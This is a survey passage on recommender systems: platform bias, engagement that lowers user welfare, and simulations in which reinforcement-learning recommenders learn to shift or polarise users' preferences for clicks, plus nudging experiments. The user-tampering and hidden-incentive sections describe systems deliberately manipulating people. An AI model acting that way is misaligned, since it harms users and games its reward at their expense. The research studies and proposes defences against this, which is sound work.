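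Under congruence, the favoured firm has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival. For example, a free website funded by advertising could spend $5,000 to improve its articles and earn an extra $1 per visitor because people would stay longer. The improvement is profitable if biased recommendations bring the site 8,000 visitors, but not if neutral ones bring 4,000. Readers may then be better off with the bias, although the rival site loses visitors and has less reason to improve.

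This distinction matters when a platform favours its own products. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service. According to de Cornière and Taylor, the effects of policies for dealing with bias depend on whether payoffs are congruent or conflicting, so a rule that suits hotel bookings may not suit free websites. Many products combine both kinds of payoff, since a seller with a secure top place could both improve its service and raise its price.

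Platforms also decide whether to recommend anything at all. *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Pires, 2025) models a recommendation as making some consumers aware of a second seller, which reduces their uncertainty about products. In the model, recommendations help consumers in mature mass markets, where the platform has no incentive to provide them, and harm consumers in young niche markets, where it does. A platform's eagerness to recommend is therefore poor evidence that its users benefit. The result conflicts with the common belief that recommenders are especially valuable in niche markets, where products are hard to discover, though it doesn't show that this belief is wrong about any particular market.

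### Recommending a product so that others learn

A recommender may also have a good reason to show someone an item that is probably not the best for her. Suppose a new restaurant has a 40% chance of being worth 10 to everyone in town and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is 4, and the usual place is worth 5, so each of a hundred diners prefers to let someone else try it. If one of them tried it and reported back, she would lose 1 on average, while the other 99, who would switch only if it was good, would gain an average total of 198.

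Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, work out how a recommender could get people to try such a product. Under the best policy, it sometimes recommends the product to a fraction of users without having learned that it is good, so that later users benefit from what the early ones find out. This over-recommendation starts very low just after release, increases gradually, and stops once the estimated probability that the product is good falls far enough.

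The recommender starts slowly because users know that some recommendations are only experiments, and they will follow one only if it is likely enough to be based on good news. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the recommender has already learned that the restaurant is good, in which case it tells everyone to go. If it has learned nothing, it can send up to 20% of diners there before its recommendation is no longer worth following. Once the chance of good news reaches 20%, it can send up to half of them. Immediately after the opening there is no news, so a recommendation would persuade nobody who reasons this way. Che and Hörner note that the recommender's own research, or users who would try the product anyway, can start the process.

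Recommending an untested restaurant can be a trade with the diner. She loses on average from that meal, but she benefits whenever other people test a restaurant for her. Over many meals she can gain much more than she loses, provided that the system spreads the bad meals among diners and experiments in order to learn about quality. An outside observer who sees one disappointing recommendation can't tell whether it was an experiment or a paid placement.

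### When engagement rises and utility falls

The models so far assume that people who stay or come back are getting something they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

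In one model, two "selves" share control of each user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 may pull the user on to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, correctly predicting how long system 1 will keep the user there.

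Four quantities describe a session. The average value of an item while the user still wants more is *v*, and the value of what she would otherwise be doing is *W*. After each item she still wants more with probability *q*. The probability that an item pulls her on impulsively is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". If she opens the app, then

expected utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

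expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that she wants and the second covers the part after she has had enough. Then she gains nothing from each item and loses *W*. The table shows the results for *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility to the user |
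|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure the number of items but not the utility. That number rises steadily with *p* until *p* passes 10/11, or about 0.91, when the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement gives the user exactly zero utility.

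This also shows that being able to leave can protect the user very little. She never ends up worse off than without the app, because she would stop opening it first, but she can lose almost everything she used to gain from it. A session of 14 items still counts as a trade if the baseline is life without the app, but each of the last nine items leaves her worse off by 1, so she would have done better to stop after the fifth. A user who underestimates how long she will stay, however, could end up worse off than without the app and still come back.

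The platform in this model wants to make users happy and assumes that longer sessions are a sign of happiness, but session length alone can't show whether utility has risen or fallen. If moreishness stays at 0 and the platform improves its content so that *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions grow from 5 items to 10 and utility doubles to 20. If *q* stays at 0.8 and moreishness rises to 5/6, sessions also grow to 10 items, but utility falls to 5.

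Moreish content isn't always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable. If *v* in the table rose in step with *p*, from 3 towards 4, the user would be best off with *p* at about 0.55, where her utility is about 11.5. Beyond that, her sessions would keep getting longer but her utility would fall. A second problem can arise without any moreishness, when content takes longer but is worth less, such as a long series of instructional videos that replaces a single short video. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. That may fit a library of reference articles better than a feed of short videos.

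The paper suggests that platforms could find out which case they are in by asking people after a session how satisfied they are. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls points to content that is valuable but too hard to stop consuming. Platforms could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the row with 14 items, the answer would be five. Reducing the regretted time beyond that point to zero would be a poor goal, though, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

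The model's most disputable assumption is that system 2 is always right. Someone who planned to watch one episode and happily watched three may feel that the plan was too strict. The model also assumes that a person's tastes stay the same, however long they watch.

### The effort of correcting a feed

A user who knows that her clicks mislead the recommender could try to click differently. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead she would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, her deliberate system 2 decides whether she opens an item, and her impulsive system 1 decides how long she stays. For example, a person might want calm music while working but listen for longer to a favourite singer whose songs distract her. A recommender that maximises engagement would therefore play the singer.

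She can change this by refusing. If the singer holds her for 20 minutes and calm music for 10, she has to accept the singer less than half the time before calm music earns the platform more. Each refusal costs her something now, since she does enjoy the singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. When most other users' behaviour pushes the system strongly towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead further than

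value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

which here is 10 / 2, or five recommendations. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look ahead further than ten. The closer the tempting item comes to the better one, the longer it takes for a refusal to pay off. A user with a long enough horizon loses a fixed amount while the system learns what she wants. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and her losses keep growing.

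A small extra signal, such as a "not interested" button, makes this easier. If pressing it takes 0.5 units of effort, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. The button helps because it lets her show the system what she wants without giving up the singer altogether. In the model, the algorithm learns who she is from the button press and responds in the way that maximises engagement. On a real platform, the company decides whether to provide the button and whether the ranking uses it.

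The calculation probably understates the effort. It assumes that she knows what each item is worth to her, and that the system already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. A real user also has to guess what the system will infer when she skips a song, which she might do because she dislikes the singer, is tired of that song or has just arrived at work.

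## Models and simulations of recommenders that change what users want or believe

Most of the economic models take a person's tastes as given and predict what a platform will offer her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender built to maximise clicks does better by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than by showing people what they already like. He thought that people with more extreme political views were easier to predict, so such systems would push users towards extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

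A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change preferences but questions whether existing ones do. Its author expects any gain from changing users to be small compared with random noise and with the gain from showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing someone's preferences from giving her new information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel will probably watch its next videos, which makes her easier to predict, but she may have wanted such videos all along.

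Russell's argument holds only if recommendations can change people's tastes, the new tastes earn the platform more, and training rewards the recommender for the change. Researchers have mostly examined the argument in simulations that assume recommendations change tastes and test whether the recommender learns to exploit this.

### How far ahead the system looks

Suppose a news app can show a reader two kinds of article. X gets an average of 0.6 clicks per round. Y gets an average of 0.3 for the first two rounds and 0.9 after that, because reading it has changed her tastes.

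| Rounds | Total clicks from X | Total clicks from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

Y yields more clicks only over more than four rounds. A system that maximises clicks therefore gains by changing the reader's tastes if it plans for ten rounds, but not if it plans for three.

Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each round of delay. If the rounds go on indefinitely, Y is worth more than X when the factor is above about 0.71. The system would choose Y if a click in the next round counts for 90% as much as a click now, and X if it counts for 50%. Long horizons matter to companies in practice. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) lists YouTube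 and Meta among those leading work on recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

A system that counts only the next click can still change tastes by accident. While exploring, it might show Y to some readers twice in a row. Y now earns 0.9 from them, so the system keeps showing it. If each article about X makes a reader like X slightly more, a system that picks X because it is the best choice today will also strengthen her taste for it.

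### Incentives that training can uncover

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a short horizon reliably removes the reward for changing people. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. A recommender's inputs are its users, so the shift can come from existing users developing new interests or from different people joining the service. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its audience then becomes easier to predict even if no reader has changed her mind, so a more extreme audience is weak evidence for Russell's claim.

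Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues worry about cases where designers wanted a system to predict people better, but it made people easier to predict instead. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, however long it trains. Giving a recommender a short horizon is supposed to hide the incentive to change users.

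To find out whether it does, they built very small "unit tests". In one of these, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the agent's reward in the current round and subtracts 1 from its reward in the next. Cooperating resembles showing Y, since both give up reward now for a better position later. An agent that trains only on its immediate reward should defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure.

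Ordinary short-sighted agents passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate rewards, but those that cooperated tended to be in a better position when scores were compared, so the selection step copied them. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating.

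One short-sighted method, Q-learning, failed even without the selection step, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and most of its defection followed defection, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates for the two actions therefore stayed close together, although defecting always gave a higher reward in the current round.

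The same kind of selection could plausibly happen in industry. A company that runs two versions of a feed for several weeks and keeps the one with the better figures favours effects that build up over those weeks, even if each version predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, and the size of the effect would depend on how much a feed can change people in that time.

In one simulation, a toy news recommender uses a small neural network to predict what each type of user will click. The top article always increases that type's interest in its topic. Users who like the top article come back more often, and those who dislike it come back less. Over 20 trials, the researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which used 20 learners. With population-based training, the recommender learned to predict clicks faster, and both the users' interests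 and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left. Population-based training caused more change in users than ordinary training only when the system's accuracy was above 60%, and it caused less change below that level.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It largely worked in the unit tests but failed in the news recommender. They stress that shift occurs in the recommender "by construction". The experiment shows that changing the training method can speed up this shift even when the stated goal stays the same.

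### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans study systems that plan ahead. They use a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, facts about the world and rewards as points, with arrows from each point to those it affects. In a simple diagram of a recommender, the recommendation affects the record of the user's clicks, which determines the reward.

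In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another point for the opinions and interests that the system can't observe. One arrow runs from this point to future clicks, and another runs from past recommendations to this point, since what people read can change what they think.

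This gives the system a second way to earn reward, because a recommendation can change a user's opinion and the changed opinion can lead to later clicks that earn reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that user tampering is learnable if the system can affect the user's opinions and raises its expected reward by doing so. To define when a system exploits tampering, they imagine repeating the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. The original system exploits tampering if the two systems would ever recommend different things in the same situation.

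The definition covers systems that take their influence on people into account, whether or not they cause harm, and leaves open which kinds of influence are wrong. It would include a music service that plays someone a little jazz each week because she may come to love it.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed each user thirty posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Whenever a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

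Thirty left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks from the strong left user if her tastes stayed the same. If ten right-wing posts (a number chosen for illustration) brought her up to the limit, they would earn 1 click and the twenty left-wing posts after them would earn 15. Angering her first would then earn 4 extra clicks.

The Q-learning system found this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing how the user responded, then mostly showed her the opposing side in the second quarter and her own side in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users and made recommendations to the centrist, whom the rule didn't affect, based on his existing tastes. It also used the strategy on new users with different starting probabilities.

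A much cruder system performed about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever source had drawn the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training led to tampering when a safer policy would have done nearly as well. The comparison is imperfect because random posts include some from the opposing side, so the crude system also polarised users somewhat by chance.

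Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Their simulation therefore shows the best policy under their rules, which a large commercial system might never find. They describe their environment as highly abstracted and suggest testing more varied users whose interests also change for reasons outside the platform. Sparr (2022) took up the idea in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, about designers who influence opinion on purpose. He simulated one agent meant to polarise users and another meant to depolarise them. He says the thesis is not meant to prove that recommenders are being used this way now, or even that they could be with current methods.

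One proposed safeguard is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original tastes predicts, so that changing her tastes earns no extra reward. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if she becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will still treat political articles as a poor choice for her.

### How simulated tastes move

A simulated user changes only according to the rules its designers gave it. The strong left user moves further left after seeing right-wing posts because the researchers wrote that rule, and the system's success in exploiting it is not evidence that real people follow it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how researchers can either borrow such rules from existing models of opinion and psychology or learn them from data.

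Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, borrow a rule called biased assimilation, under which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers *p* and an item's features as a list *q*. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives *p · q*, which measures how much she likes the item. After she consumes it, her tastes become

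p + η × (p · q) × q

rescaled so that the list keeps the same overall length. The number η (eta) sets how impressionable she is.

For example, suppose a listener scores 0.8 for folk and 0.6 for jazz, η is 0.5, and a service plays her only jazz. After one song, her jazz score rises to 0.75 and her folk score falls to 0.66. After five songs, she scores 0.98 for jazz and 0.17 for folk, so she now enjoys jazz almost as much as anyone can in this model.

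The service can therefore please her just by finding something she likes slightly and playing it repeatedly. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, however long this continues, the total enjoyment lost compared with a perfect match stays below a fixed limit. If the service plays each user the item closest to her tastes, people with similar but distinct tastes all converge on the same item, which the paper calls mode collapse. High ratings in this model are weak evidence of how well the service understood users' original tastes.

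Dean and Morgenstern then ask how a service could please people without changing them. Always playing the item closest to a listener's tastes fails, because her tastes keep moving towards it. A random mixture can work if the items' effects on her tastes cancel out. For a listener who likes folk and jazz equally, the service could choose at random between songs that are mostly folk with some jazz and songs that are mostly jazz with some folk. The proof assumes that the catalogue has suitable items around her tastes and that she becomes less impressionable over time. The service also has to know her original tastes, which is difficult because every song it plays to learn them changes her tastes a little.

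The model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which would create the opposite feedback loop. A listener who got bored enough of hearing only jazz would drift back to folk without any help from the service.

### Users who hold back

The listener in that model takes whatever the service plays. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let the user decide whether to click, and they add a pull back towards her original opinion. Opinions run from −1 (against an issue) to +1 (in favour). If she clicks, her next opinion is

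α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × opinion in the item

and if she doesn't, it is a weighted average of her original and current opinions alone.

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and a platform keeps showing articles in favour to someone who starts at −1. After one click she is at 0, after two at 0.2, and she eventually settles at 0.25. If she then stops clicking, she moves to −0.5, then −0.8, and gradually returns to −1.

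A user who always clicks ends up with an opinion somewhere between her original one and the platform's content. A user who steadily clicks less returns to her original opinion but eventually stops using the platform. Under a third policy, she avoids quitting by clicking less only while her opinion is further from the original than she is willing to accept. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds friends who keep reading the recommended articles and influence her. She still drifts less in expectation if she clicks less often whenever her opinion has moved too far. When both the articles and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run. She gives up some enjoyment by clicking less, so the policy suits people who care enough about keeping their opinions.

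This requires the user to remember her original opinion, notice how far she has moved from it and blame the feed for the change, which is a lot to expect. The model also counts every departure from her first opinion as a loss, even one that results from a good argument.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model differs from the earlier ones on how recommendations change users and whether the change can be undone. In their model, someone who opposes a policy comes to support it more after reading articles in favour of it, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a left-wing user who sees right-wing posts becomes more partisan. A break from the feed undoes the change in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, but nothing in Dean and Morgenstern's model would bring the folk listener back. Which remedy works depends on which model is closer to the truth, and only observations of real people can settle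 that.

### Penalising shifts before release

Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating, before a company releases a recommender, how it would change people. Using records of what users saw and chose, they train a model to infer each user's current preferences and predict their next ones. They then simulate the new recommender. It picks a list of items, the model predicts the user's choice, and the simulation adds that choice to the user's history before the next round.

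Their other proposal is to penalise a recommender for moving too far from "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to cause much trouble. Their two reference points are the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. A penalised system has to choose items that the user would value under both of these sets of preferences as well as her current ones.

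They tested this on simulated users who shift their tastes partly towards what they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which made them more profitable to serve, so the system had an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The table shows how much the users' chosen items were worth under each standard.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
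|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, measured as the value of users' choices by their current tastes. By their initial tastes, those choices were worth about zero. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon system chose items that users valued by all three standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that few companies would willingly accept.

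These figures come from the true simulated preferences, which a real company could never see. It would have to rely on the learned model's estimates. The unpenalised long-horizon system's three values add up to 6.33, but the model estimated 8.91. The penalised system scored 16.05, and the model estimated 14.87. The model ranked the two systems correctly but understated the difference between them by more than a third.

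Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people may change in more complicated ways. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice. Their method relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but it still worked fairly well when they made that assumption slightly wrong.

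A random feed is also an odd stand-in for users' natural tastes. If most of a platform's videos are about celebrities, a random feed is mostly about celebrities, and the tastes it produces count as natural. Random feeds aren't neutral, either. Dean and Morgenstern cite a 2019 result by Hązła and colleagues that people who follow the biased assimilation rule eventually split into two opposite camps, even if they all see the same randomly chosen content.

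Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a principle of bounded influence, which limits how far a system may move a person's expected preferences from what they would be under a reference system. They don't specify which reference system to use. The principle limits both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose a reader's interest in long articles would stay at 0.50 under the reference system, but a video feed lowers it to 0.48, 0.45 and then 0.41. The gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, which add up to 0.16. If the limits were 0.2 for the total and 0.08 for any single gap, the feed would meet the first but exceed the second with its last gap.

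Kanwal and Tran suggest that the reference could be minimal intervention in some settings, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They set out a framework but propose no values for the limits, and they don't test whether a platform could estimate the gaps well enough to enforce those limits.

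### Which tastes should judge the change

Even a perfect forecast of how a recommender will change someone leaves open which of her tastes should count, as with the taste for video C that autoplay created. Suppose that clicks in the news example measure enjoyment exactly, and that the reader's taste for X stays the same while her taste for Y grows. The totals over five rounds depend on which of her tastes judge them:

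| Standard | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Her tastes at each moment | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Her tastes at the end | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The data don't show which row is correct. A recommender that maximises engagement uses the second row, even though no one decided that it should.

Carroll and colleagues returned to this problem in 2024 with a formal model in which a system's actions can change people's preferences. According to Kanwal and Tran, the model shows that existing training methods already favour the preferences people have at particular times. Systems that learn by imitating people favour the early preferences visible in the behaviour they imitate. Language models trained on people's ratings of their answers favour later preferences, because people give the ratings after the interaction. Systems that optimise only for the near term have less incentive to shape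 future preferences, but they perform somewhat worse.

One cautious solution is to allow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Showing Y would fail this test if the reader would otherwise have read X, because Y suits her starting tastes less well. A piano course that a child dislikes at first and later treasures would also fail. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that following the rule would often mean doing nothing.

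Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of events by the person's preferences at the end, a condition they call reflective endorsement. By itself, this would favour Y and could justify almost any lasting change, so they combine it with other conditions, including bounded influence and a rule that the system must not make a person's factual beliefs less accurate. A feed could then still earn approval by changing someone's tastes, but not by a very large amount. The size of the change allowed depends on the baseline and limits that its designers choose.

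## Controlled experiments on recommendations as nudges

Simulated users respond to recommendations as researchers programmed them to. To find out how real people respond, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a recommendation and compare their choices. Jesse and Jannach drew on 63 papers to collect 87 nudging mechanisms that such experiments could test, and sorted them into four groups.

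| Group | Mechanisms | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision information | 45 | What people read about the options | Rewording a description |
| Decision structure | 23 | How the options are arranged | Setting a default |
| Social decision appeal | 11 | What people learn about others | Showing what most customers chose |
| Decision assistance | 8 | Help with carrying out a plan | Reminding someone of a goal |

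By their count, an ordinary ranked list already contains 14 of these mechanisms. It hides most of the catalogue, ranks the rest, saves the user effort and often shows what other people liked or bought. Some of the 14 overlap, such as "simplification" and "change ease and convenience", so the count is approximate.

Many of the 87 techniques in the catalogue lack evidence. The literature explicitly linked only 22 of them to a psychological effect, and Jesse and Jannach found studies of only 18 in recommender systems. Of the eleven studies that measured users' behaviour, eight reported that at least one nudge worked.

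### Predicted ratings as anchors

When people estimate a quantity, their answers tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. A recommender can trigger it by showing a predicted rating, such as "4.5 stars for you", beside a film.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how a recommender's displayed ratings affect people's own. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. They could have relied entirely on their own experience, but the displayed ratings still influenced theirs. The effect was linear, so a prediction twice as far off moved people's ratings about twice as far. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the displayed rating partly as advice.

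In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues cite these experiments and a 2003 study by Cosley and colleagues as evidence that people give higher ratings after seeing an artificially raised predicted rating and lower ratings after seeing an artificially lowered one. They add that predicted ratings can also distort economic behaviour.

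Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect without displaying a number in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*. Thirty people listened to ten-second excerpts of songs they had already classed as liked or disliked. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted "like" or "dislike", and afterwards they rated the song from 1 to 9. A prediction of "dislike" lowered the ratings of songs they liked by 0.78 points, and a prediction of "like" raised the ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Both shifts are less than a tenth of the scale's range.

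The participants used three recommenders, whose predictions were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. They trusted the most accurate one most, and this difference appeared within the first ten songs. If they had treated the predictions purely as information, they should have followed the first recommender, ignored the second and expected the opposite of what the third predicted. But in the main analysis, a recommender's accuracy had no detectable effect on how far its predictions moved their ratings.

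A further analysis adjusted for each song's rating under the 50% recommender. After a prediction of "dislike", people rated the same songs 0.26 points lower with the most accurate recommender than with the least accurate one. There was no such difference for predictions of "like". The evidence that trust strengthens the effect is tentative, because the result appeared only after this adjustment and in a small sample.

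People may change a rating to match what they think the researchers expect, even if they enjoyed the song no more or less. Cheung and colleagues recorded brain activity while the music played and found that it differed slightly between liked and disliked songs, but they found no overall difference between songs that followed a "like" prediction and songs that followed a "dislike" prediction. The predictions may therefore have changed what people reported more than what they felt, although an experiment with thirty people could easily miss a small effect.

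### How anchored ratings contaminate the data

Companies treat ratings as the truth about what people like when they train recommenders and check their accuracy. Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for a recommendation's influence on the rating someone gives afterwards.

In a hypothetical example, a viewer's real enjoyment of a film is worth 3 stars, but the service predicts 4, and the prediction pulls her rating three tenths of the way towards it, to 3.3. The service records an error of 0.7, although its real error was 1. Engineers then test a new model on the saved ratings, and it predicts 2.5. That is only 0.5 away from her real enjoyment but 0.8 away from her recorded rating, so the new model looks worse than the old one. The engineers keep the old model because its predictions influenced the test data.

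Missing ratings distort the data further. People mostly watch films they expect to like, and recommenders strengthen this pattern by showing them such films. Suppose 100 horror fans would each give a film 5 stars and 100 other people would each give it 2. If 50 of the fans and 5 of the others watch and rate it, its average rating is 4.7, but it would be 3.5 if all 200 people rated it.

Engineers can correct for this by weighting each rating by one divided by the probability of observing it. Each fan's rating then counts twice and everyone else's counts twenty times, which brings the average back to 3.5. In practice, engineers have to estimate those probabilities, and a few ratings with very large weights can make the result unstable. The method also can't correct anchored ratings. If anchoring raised a rating from 3 to 3.3, reweighting leaves it at 3.3.

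The two problems can make each other worse. If a service overrates a film, it shows the film to many people, and their anchored ratings partly confirm the mistake. If it underrates one, few people see the film and the service collects little evidence that it was wrong.

### Position, defaults and decoys

People click mostly on the first few results of an internet search, but those results are usually also the most relevant, so click records alone can't show how much the order matters. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, separated order from relevance by choosing at random which products to promote. They asked regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and told them they would receive it. They marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. Because of the random choice,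 sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

One group used a search page that moved the sponsored books up among the top results. Another used a chatbot that put them first in a row of suggestions and described every book in neutral language. Readers picking at random would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With the search page, 22.4% chose one, which was not distinguishable from chance. With the chatbot, 26.8% did, which was above chance but not significantly different from the search page's rate.

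Each group had about 400 people, and the margin of error for the search page runs from 18.3% to 26.5%, so a large effect of position is unlikely. These readers had a reason to look beyond the first result because they expected to receive the book. Someone who wants a video to fill five minutes may take whatever comes first. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of leaving an item out altogether, as recommenders do with most of a large catalogue.

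A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. People tend to keep it because changing takes effort, giving up what they already have feels like a loss, and they put off decisions. A recommender can use this tendency by preselecting a route or delivery option, or by playing the next video automatically.

Jesse and Jannach list defaults among the two mechanisms studied most in recommenders, but only four papers had studied them. One proposed a conceptual model, and two reported no significant effects of nudging. The fourth reported a positive result, but it studied defaults together with feedback and a simplified presentation of complex choices, so it doesn't isolate the effect of defaults. Defaults may still matter a great deal in recommenders, but these papers are weak evidence that they do.

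A decoy is an option that makes another one look better. Suppose a shop offers headphones with a 20-hour battery for $60 and a pair with a 40-hour battery for $100. Some customers can't decide whether the longer battery life is worth the extra $40. The shop then adds a pair with a 35-hour battery for $110. This pair costs more than the $100 pair and has a shorter battery life, so nobody has a reason to buy it, but it gives undecided customers an easy comparison that favors the $100 pair.

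A recommender could create decoys without anyone intending it, by listing similar products together. If it learned from the sales of whole lists, it could also learn to keep a decoy that nobody buys, whereas a recommender that scores each item by its own clicks would tend to drop the decoy. Jesse and Jannach found only two studies of decoys in recommenders, and they list one of them, by Lee and colleagues (2011), as having no significant effects. Recommenders could plausibly nudge people with decoys, but there is very little evidence that this works.

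### Social proof and explanations

People often take other people's choices as a sign of quality, a shortcut called social proof. Recommenders use it in labels such as "customers also bought". They can also explain why they suggest an item, and the wording of the explanation can nudge users.

Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested both in two experiments with 529 people in total. Participants chose instant coffee in one experiment and a hotel in Vienna in the other. They first ranked the features they cared about, such as a dark roast or a central location. The software then offered items that matched these preferences, half of them more sustainable and half less sustainable. A large language model wrote an explanation of at most 50 words for each item, in one of four versions.

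| What the explanation mentioned | Chose a more sustainable item |
|---|---|
| Only the person's own preferences | 51% |
| Also the recyclable packaging or environmental certificate | 54% |
| Also the benefit of that packaging or certificate | 69% |
| Also that other customers had chosen the item for that reason | 67% |

Simply naming the certificate or packaging made no significant difference to what people chose, although they found these explanations more useful than those that left it out. A company that only asked users what they thought of its explanations would therefore have rated this version a success. Describing the benefit, which Halimeh and colleagues call framing, and mentioning other customers both changed people's choices and made choosing feel easier. People were about equally satisfied with their choices in all four groups.

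Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the two effective versions changed how people reached a decision without changing what they believed, which would make them nudges in Burr and colleagues' sense. But people who read about the benefits also rated the sustainability impact about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than people who read only the name of the certificate. The framing may have worked partly by changing what people expected from the product.

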